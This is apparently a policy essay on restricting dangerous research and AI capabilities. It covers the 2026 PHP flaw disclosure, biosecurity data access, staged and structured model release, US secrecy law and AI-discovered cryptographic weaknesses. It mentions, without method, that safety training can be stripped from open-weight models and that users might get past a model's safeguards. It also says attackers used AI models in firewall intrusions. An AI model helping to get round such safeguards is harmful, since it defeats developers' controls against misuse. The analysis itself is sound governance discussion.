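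Until the agreed date, everyone who knows about the flaw is supposed to keep quiet. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels created in 1999 that show how far recipients may share a message. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, a blog post by the website security company Akamai, acknowledges that the process isn't legally binding and works only because the participants want it to.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

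PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) summarises the PHP maintainers' account of how they handled a fault deep in the language. In 2024 a developer working through the findings of a security audit noticed signs of the fault. Nobody knew of a way to attack it, so the maintainers dealt with clearer problems first. They considered several repairs but could not agree on one, partly because the repairs might have broken existing software. They later called the delay an organisational failure.

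On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit. On 11 August one of its researchers reported that the old fault would let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Later in August another firm, Wiz, found a second way to exploit the fault, and OpenAI found one more in September. AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, helped with the investigation, while people assessed the reports and decided on the repairs. The same-day reports would be less surprising if both teams had used similar tools on the same code.

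The maintainers planned to release patches on 22 October. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), they sent the patches early to Linux distributors and to companies that support older versions, so that most users could update at once. The plan failed within a day. The times below are in UTC and come mostly from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account. Amazon's observation comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

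| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The maintainers announce the release and bring it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of a working attack |
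| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes programs containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The maintainers release the patches |

A self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other PHP users was one of the first people to post the catalogue numbers. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologises and explains that a contact, who had heard it from someone else, had said there was no embargo. The person who first shared the news had not passed on the embargo's terms.

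Chainguard had received the patches early, like other distributors, so it knew the terms. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation accused the company of disregarding weeks of coordination. Attackers could study the repaired programs to work out the flaws while most users still had no patch. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted several researchers and released the fix to everyone, not only his customers. The scanning had begun almost four hours before Chainguard's release, so the company did not start it, though it may have helped attackers who were still guessing at the flaws.

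### What the attackers did

Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release and millions soon afterwards. London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. So did the website that carried the Australian cyber agency's advice about the flaws.

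Far fewer attacks succeeded. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, wrote on 29 October that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six. Another firm, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls and blamed a Chinese group, which had concentrated on servers that appeared to belong to a body affiliated with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that the firewalls' maker, Palo Alto Networks, confirmed the findings, but puts the number of firewalls at 25. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes later attacks on another company's security devices, some using destructive tools. But experts told ITPro about three weeks after the release that the threat had been overblown, because a working attack depends on details of each server that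 an outsider cannot easily learn.

It is hard to blame the leak for the worst of this. Most of the firewall attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, after the patches were out, and the attackers had written their own version for that equipment. If the release had gone to plan, they could still have studied the patches, and perhaps broken in, a day later. The leak certainly deprived administrators of advance notice. The attempt on 17 October suggests that somebody outside the group told in advance already knew, in which case a longer embargo would have been dangerous.

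The slow spread of the patches probably mattered more. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cites figures from the firm Censys showing that more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Censys counted over 50 million exposed servers, but the estimates Akamai cites range from two million to a little over five million, so the unpatched share may be no more reliable than the total.

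Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) argues that AI has made the usual 90-day disclosure window pointless. The PHP case only partly supports this. The maintainers released a patch 71 days after Calif's report, and the first known attack attempt came on day 67, so the bug seems to have stayed secret for most of that time. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have passed on 25 September, before a patch was ready. A shorter deadline also would not have given more staff to the PHP Foundation, which had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The maintainers were also sorting through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

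### A keeper for sensitive biology

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a group led by Microsoft researchers. Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for anything dangerous, and the group had found gaps in those checks. It treated the gaps like a software flaw, working on a repair with the suppliers of the screening software before publishing.

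The paper leaves out some of the data and computer code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the missing material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want any of it must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use and share the files. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the risk subsides, and the arrangement provides for a successor in case IBBIS can no longer run the service. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for it.

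No such organisation controlled access to the bird flu papers. They were also a harder case, because health services in many countries might have needed the details, whereas the DNA-screening files are useful mainly to screening specialists. The company behind the DNA-screening research also funds IBBIS, which controls access to it. This is slightly awkward, although an endowment gives IBBIS more independence than a yearly grant would.

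### Restricting data before anyone trains on them

Some biological AI models work much like chatbots but learn from DNA instead of text. In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities proposed restricting a narrow set of the data that could train them, mainly data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the proposal, which would treat such data somewhat like medical records and leave most biological data open.

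Some developers already leave virus data out of training. But if they publish the model and the data are on the web, someone else can train the model further on the missing data. Leaving the data out therefore achieves little unless someone also controls access to them. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the proposers, wants to prevent anonymous downloads while letting legitimate researchers keep their access.

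One objection is that much of the information is already public. Yassif, who supports managed access and writes for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, thinks trying to remove existing data from the internet would be futile and could harm research and public health. Yassif would instead control access to the very large datasets that future models will need and that laboratories have yet to produce. This is more practical, but it doesn't limit what people can already do with existing data.

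Nobody has settled how much data to restrict, either. A rule limited to human pathogens might miss other data from which a model could learn much the same thing, and a broader rule would cover a lot of ordinary biology. Restrictions can also cause delays. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories quickly published which mutations helped the virus evade antibody drugs, and health officials used such findings to decide which drugs to stop giving. A scheme that made every hospital laboratory wait for approval could lead to more deaths in the next outbreak, so it would need a fast route for emergencies.

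There is also little evidence of danger. Pannu does not claim to know that AI will design a deadly virus, but argues that the worst case is worth preventing because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI can do. This is somewhat persuasive because nobody can recall data after release. But the same argument could justify restricting almost anything, so it is important that the proposers also want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

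### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI released GPT-2, its text-writing program, in stages. In February 2019 it published a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November, giving people time to look for misuse at each stage. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions privately with a few research groups.

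By August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to build and publish their own copy of the largest model. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That result is consistent with the precaution being either useful or needless. GPT-2 also wrote so poorly by later standards that its harmlessness is weak evidence about stronger models.

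In 2020 OpenAI instead kept GPT-3 on its own computers, and customers sent in text and received a reply. Toby Shevlane, who had written about GPT-2 with Dafoe, later called this kind of arrangement "structured access", meaning that people can use a model without possessing it. The company can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account or quickly improve its safeguards. It can't do any of these things when the program is on somebody else's computer.

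Researchers with this kind of access usually cannot examine the model's inner workings, and they depend on the company to keep it running. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that many published studies had relied on. The company restored access for researchers only after they complained.

### Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. The partners were to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Glasswing was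 meant to give defenders the kind of head start that coordinated disclosure gives them on a single flaw, but on many flaws at once.

By November Anthropic was restricting access differently, releasing one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

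This suits honest users better than Glasswing did, because a person who wants help with a novel or a tax return no longer has to wait until the model is safe to give to hackers. It also relies more on the safeguards. In April outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could not try to trick it. Since November, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards or steals an approved organisation's password may reach much of what Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

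### Why nobody can take back open weights

Structured access works only while the company keeps the model's weights to itself. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it approved, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

Many developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Anyone can then copy the weights, run the model privately and often remove its safety training with a little further training. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, argues that after such a release the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. A company can start with controlled access and publish the weights later, as OpenAI more or less did with GPT-2, but it cannot restore controlled access once the weights are public.

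Supporters of open models see the developer's loss of control as a benefit because no single company can then decide who uses a model or for what. Researchers can take an open model apart, change it and repeat one another's experiments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to an outside company, and a small firm can keep using one if its supplier raises prices or goes bankrupt.

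Both sides can cite the attack on the Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Dream found that the attackers had used DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese families of open-weight models, and found signs that they had also installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not necessarily keep attackers from using it. But Anthropic can close an account once it notices the abuse, while nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy of Kimi. Dream's findings do not show whether the attackers would have failed without AI.

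When a model adds little to what people can already do, the benefits of openness should usually outweigh the risks. The case for openness is weaker when a model could help an amateur do something that previously took an expert team, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

### Who gets in

Whoever runs a restricted release usually chooses large organisations they already know as the insiders. This can be sensible, as when the maintainers of PHP told the big distributors first and could reach millions of servers through a few people. But somebody who runs a small website on an old version learns of the danger at the same time as the attackers. According to Tom's Hardware, around 73% of PHP installations were on unsupported versions, though the maintainers did publish bare patches for some of them.

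Early access is also worth money. Akamai complains that some security firms use it for marketing and race to publish first. Akamai sells security too, but Calif's video and Chainguard's early release make the complaint credible, whatever the two companies' motives were.

Glasswing raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all partners, and all had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Their presence does not prove favouritism, because so much of the world runs on their products that any reasonable list would have included them, but it does show why the company should not make the choice alone. A published rule for admission, with some places kept for small projects and foreign health services, would let outsiders judge whether a refusal was fair. Being a partner also does not guarantee safety. Palo Alto Networks was one, and attackers still broke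 into its customers' firewalls six months later.

### Safety or business

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and a breakdown of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

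Other companies have also become less forthcoming. Academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may have come from changes the researchers made to some of their criteria.

The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but they lead to somewhat different behaviour. A company that fears misuse can still show the details to a regulator or auditor in confidence, and it has no safety reason to hide facts that are useless to an attacker, such as whether it trained on copyrighted books. A company that fears competitors or lawsuits has reason to hide both the details and facts like these. The silence about training data since GPT-4 looks more like the result of the second motive.

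Holding back Mythos Preview is better evidence of concern for safety, because Anthropic gave up sales, but it is not conclusive, because the exclusivity also brought the model a great deal of attention. The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about open weights raise the same doubt, since both companies would gain if rules made it harder for rivals to release models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, call this regulatory capture. The warnings may still be true, and open-model companies have a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

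### How long a head start lasts

Outsiders had a copy of GPT-2's largest model after about six months of secrecy. The best open-weight models now trail the strongest closed ones by months, so defenders who get a new model early should not count on a head start much longer than that.

Suppose attackers obtain an equally good model six months after the insiders do, and the insiders use that time to look for flaws like the one in PHP. That flaw took 71 days to go from report to patch, and four weeks later more than half of the servers still lacked the patch. At that pace, if the insiders found a flaw after about the first twelve weeks, more than half of the affected servers would still be unpatched when the attackers got their model. Faster repair would help, but for equipment that owners rarely update, such as an old firewall, six months may not be enough even if the insiders find the flaw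 on the first day.

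## When governments restrict research findings

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it could not stop anyone else who found the same software flaws from publishing them. American law can make a finding secret no matter who discovered it, but each law covers only a particular subject or applies only at a particular moment, such as when an inventor files for a patent. None of these laws fits a mathematical discovery that a company makes with its own money, which is what worried the National Security Agency in 2026.

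### How a finding becomes secret

Most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document after deciding that its release would harm national security. Presidential orders limit this power to information that the government owns, controls or has someone produce for it, so the work of a professor without a government contract will not normally be classified.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data about making or using atomic weapons, or about producing the material for them, are secret from the moment they exist until officials release them. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Even a bomb design that a student worked out from library books would be a government secret.

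The US government can also impose secrecy on inventors, but only when they apply for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review an application, and if they think publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order blocks the patent, lasts a year and can be renewed. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years.

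Export controls apply when information crosses a border, so the Dutch government demanded a licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper. The American rules also treat sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the country as an export. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly because he had let Chinese and Iranian graduate students see data from an Air Force project on drones. Published research is mostly exempt, so publishing is often the best way for a scientist to avoid export controls.

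In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego, days before it opened. A National Academies panel then found that universities accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive meant to settle which controls applied to university research. It told agencies to classify fundamental research if national security required control, and otherwise to leave it unrestricted except where Congress had restricted it by law. Funders can now attach limits on sharing information to risky biology grants. These limits are hard to reconcile with the directive, since the research is unclassified.

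The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and contrasts it with a company's proprietary research. It therefore gives little protection to an AI company that does not publish its results.

| Legal tool | When it takes hold | Could it stop a company from publishing its own mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | When an official classifies the information | Rarely, unless the government paid for the work or controls it |
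| Atomic Energy Act | When the information comes into existence | Only if it concerns nuclear weapons or their material |
| Patent secrecy order | After the inventor applies for a patent | Only if the company has applied for one |
| Export control | When the information goes abroad or to a foreigner | Usually not, though sharing it privately may need a licence |

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

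The American government has seriously tested the born-secret rule against the press only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a freelance journalist with no access to classified information. He had read public documents, toured factories and interviewed scientists, and he wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb kept citizens out of the debate over it. The magazine sent drafts to outside readers, and one draft reached the Department of Energy.

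The government went to court in March to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, but Warren thought this case was different. The Pentagon Papers were historical documents, and no statute had authorised the government to suppress them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act allowed injunctions. Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

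The 1979 court order that barred *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb lasted about six months. A researcher working for the magazine's defence found weapons reports on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where officials had declassified them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about bombs as a hobby, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

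The injunction bound the magazine and its writer, Morland, but Hansen was free to work from the same public sources. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland was at least roughly right, which nobody outside the weapons programme could otherwise have known for certain.

Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, and a country would need an atomic bomb and a large industry to make any use of it. That makes the case a poor guide to findings that one person could apply with a laptop. The appeal judges heard the arguments but never ruled, so the law is still unsettled on whether the government may suppress nuclear ideas that a private citizen works out alone.

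### What patent secrecy did to later invention

Court cases that test a restriction don't show how much harm it did. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), by the economist Daniel Gross, tries to measure that harm for patent secrecy in the Second World War. The Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications during the war, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Because so many orders began and ended within a few years, Gross could follow the inventions and the firms afterwards.

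He compared firms' patenting in the technologies where they had received orders with their patenting in other technologies, before and after the war. Firms moved away from the affected technologies, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The inventions under orders also reached the market less often and led to fewer later inventions than similar ones without orders. However, the orders did appear to keep the technology out of public view, as intended.

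Officials chose the most sensitive inventions, so these may have differed from the others in ways that no comparison can remove. Demand for some of them must have collapsed when the war ended. An order also both stopped other people from learning about the invention and denied the inventor a patent. A firm that abandoned radio electronics may have cared more about the patent, in which case the study overstates how secrecy alone would affect a field where nobody needs patents. Still, the effects outlasted the orders by about fifteen years. Gross could count the lost inventions, but he had no way to measure what the orders denied to Germany and Japan.

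### Cryptographers and the NSA before 2000

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) had little need to restrict cryptography, because hardly anyone outside governments studied it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, and began publishing their work. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing in his own name, warned an engineering society that its conferences might break the export laws. In 1978 the Patent Office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within months.

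Admiral Inman, then the NSA's director, asked for a less confrontational arrangement. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could suggest cuts, an advisory committee would review disputes, and the author would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm the field. Some researchers sent in papers, and the agency seldom objected, but others never took part and the practice faded.

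A 1989 case showed how easily one person could undo such an arrangement. Ralph Merkle of Xerox had written a paper on new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox complied, but copies had already gone to outside readers. One of them passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and nobody was prosecuted.

In the 1990s the government relied on export control instead, treating strong encryption software as a weapon. American companies could generally sell abroad only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found the right key in three and a half hours by searching through them. Searching for a 128-bit key, which American customers could already use, would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

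The rules also produced some absurd results. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had program code printed in it, but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) recounts hearing that many NSA cryptographers kept a copy of the book by their desks in those years and could consult it but not cite it.

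Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread around the world, and closed the case in 1996 without charges. In 1999 an appeals court held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before they could do so. As with *The Progressive*, there was no final ruling.

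Weak encryption remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The restriction was meant to keep strong codes from foreigners, but it still left Americans exposed fifteen years after it ended. After that experience officials mostly left the mathematicians alone. According to a 2026 technology review from Stanford, nobody had pushed to regulate basic research in cryptography for several decades.

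### Three findings in 2026

AI companies reported three separate sets of results that year, and much of the public alarm came from confusing them.

| Finding | What it affects | Is that in use? | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, 28 July | A proposed standard for digital signatures | No | The attack |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | The mathematics behind two new encryption standards | Yes, but the attack is impractical | Four papers and an outside review |
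| Undisclosed weaknesses, 2 to 5 December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Yes | An announcement with no methods and no named algorithms |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing "post-quantum" codes to replace today's main public-key codes, which a large enough quantum computer would break. Nobody has yet built such a machine. HAWK was one of the candidates, and experts had examined it for more than two years. On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours. Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026) reports that the attack cut the work needed to break a small test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. A calculation that would previously have taken some 23,000 years now took three hours on a server.

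Larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to break. But its designers would have had to enlarge the keys so much that the scheme lost its advantage over its rivals, and they withdrew it the next day. Nobody's data depended on HAWK, so there was no reason to delay publication. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was choosing new codes anyway.

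According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team had also been working on HAWK, attacking it by a different mathematical route with the help of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model.

The second set of results concerned lattices, repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two NIST standards already in use are based on them. According to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026), Anthropic showed draft papers to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and also to the US government. Word got out before the company was ready. On 26 November the journal *Nature* asked in a headline whether AI had cracked internet encryption, but noted that this was only a rumour. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* recounts how the rumour became more specific over the following weekend. Elon Musk wrote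 that he had heard one of the leading laboratories had broken 2048-bit RSA, a code widely used in online banking, and Anthropic's share price rose 15%.

The four papers, published on 30 November, concerned lattices, not RSA. One gave a method by which a quantum computer could in theory solve some of the lattice problems faster than before, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. For real keys, it would be slower than known attacks. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* puts the number of operations above the number of atoms in the observable universe. Three of the papers increased confidence in a related type of lattice. The same evening, a newly formed group of 21 cryptographers published its own assessment, which agreed that current standards were not in danger and advised everyone to keep adopting them.

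Some mathematicians were angry about the two weeks of silence. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Elliot Glazer calling it shameful because the results never needed to be secret and the secrecy had caused a panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the people who could not wait for the papers. Two weeks is a short time to check a difficult proof, and the reviewers' statement was probably the most useful thing anyone published that week. But once the rumours extended to RSA, Anthropic could have denied that claim in a sentence without revealing anything, and it did not do so that weekend.

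### The weaknesses nobody has described

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum codes at once. The accompanying guidance lists methods to remove, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but includes no claim that anyone has broken them (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer in Florida, said he was surprised and that such warnings were "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

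The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on the record that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He told journalists that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

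On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They were also moving their own systems to the new codes by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop similar attacks.

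The information above is official, but the rest comes from the press, starting with the New York Times report of 3 December on the NSA's request to suspend research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds, citing the Financial Times, that the request followed a discovery other than the lattice work, and that the agency wanted any further research done by tightly defined teams in close contact with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that private talks had been going on since the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. He reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He named no sources and could not say whether every company had paused.

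The companies seem to have kept running some tests. Khaleej Times took their statement as confirmation, since the companies defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release and argued against slowing legitimate research.

Officials are also reportedly considering rules that would require security clearances for people doing this work and let the government see their findings first. Either rule would go much further than a request. Clearances normally go to citizens, so many of the foreign mathematicians at these companies would have to work on something else. VandeHei describes something already close to regulation. He says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or withdrawn several. If he is right, a company may hesitate to refuse the agency's request even though no law requires it to agree.

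### The case for keeping the method secret

Replacing the world's codes takes years. The government's schedule, set by an executive order in June 2026, gives agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Britain aims to move its highest-priority systems to new codes by the end of 2030. Publishing a working attack tomorrow would give attackers years to use it, whereas a software patch usually spreads within days or weeks.

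Even after the move to new codes, keeping the method for breaking the old one secret would protect messages that were sent earlier. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New codes will not protect a diplomat's email that somebody recorded in 2024, but it stays unreadable until someone can break the old code. This is a good reason to keep the method secret even after the old code has been replaced.

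The agencies could warn people without revealing the method, and the warning seems to have worked. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the NSA's call on the day it came out. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would stop using a widespread code called P-256. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, mostly without users noticing.

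The request to pause research needs a further argument. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work. China cannot steal an attack that the companies have not developed, so a pause makes sense if China is more likely to steal the attack than to discover it independently. The companies say they have restricted access and tightened security, but they have suffered thefts before, and the NSA has more experience than they do of what a determined foreign service can get.

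### The case against

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to put cryptography on a mathematical footing, accepts the caution about disclosure but rejects the pause. She calls responsible disclosure essential where people need time to assess a threat and protect themselves (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she argues against slowing discovery, because people come to trust codes by seeing them survive attacks, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has an interest in selling more of them, but cryptographers with nothing to sell have held the same view for decades.

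Her point about independent discovery has historical support. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, invented public-key cryptography in secret between 1970 and 1974. American academics, unaware of this work, published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and the British government kept its work secret for another twenty years. AI has probably shortened the interval between independent discoveries. Two teams attacked HAWK at about the same time, and two companies found the December weaknesses. In the simple model of rediscovery described earlier, every additional searcher reduces how long a secret can be expected to last. If governments alone could exploit the weaknesses, as Whitehouse implies, then the likely attackers are also the people best able to find them independently.

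The companies quoted Goldwasser in their statement, but they follow only part of her advice. She attributes the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent peer review, and their methods have had neither in public. Continuing the research in secret gives the companies and the government early warning, but it gives other cryptographers nothing to test and does not help them judge whether the replacement codes have a related fault.

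Outsiders could not judge the danger either. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had published one short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. As he understood it, the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy, so others had to guess. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main families of today's public-key codes were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everyone was reading too much into the warning. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which codes the NSA had told people to remove and inferred that one common family might be vulnerable to an attack that needs no quantum computer.

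If Valsorda guessed right, the agency's advice gave away much of the secret. It is difficult to tell people what to replace without telling attackers what is weak. Once attackers can make the same guess, withholding the name mainly hurts organisations that have no expert to make it for them, such as a hospital or small bank. Soghoian worries that such organisations will rush the change without proper testing and take important systems offline.

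He also asks whether the NSA already knew. The agency breaks codes as well as recommending them, so it would have had a strong motive to keep such a weakness secret. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal the software flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers mathematical attacks. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence that the NSA didn't know. But he was relying on what his American partners had told him, and an agency that had used the weakness for years would have been unlikely to admit it.

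People distrust the NSA on cryptography because of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST once approved. Codes depend on random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever designed the generator could have built in a way to predict its output, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had done so. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products, although RSA denied trying to weaken its products. NIST withdrew its approval in 2014. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 in 2015 to stop NIST from consulting the NSA on altering standards, but that the final bill left the measure out. Its sponsor, Thomas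 Massie, now thinks AI will inevitably find more back doors.

Nothing made public so far suggests that the December weaknesses are a backdoor. The companies describe them as a property of the mathematics, and the codes the NSA now recommends went through years of open competition in which academics around the world tried to break them. The agency's record is also mixed. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen a national encryption standard against differential cryptanalysis, which academics had not yet discovered. But a user who remembers Dual_EC can't tell from a short notice whether the agency is strengthening encryption or weakening it.

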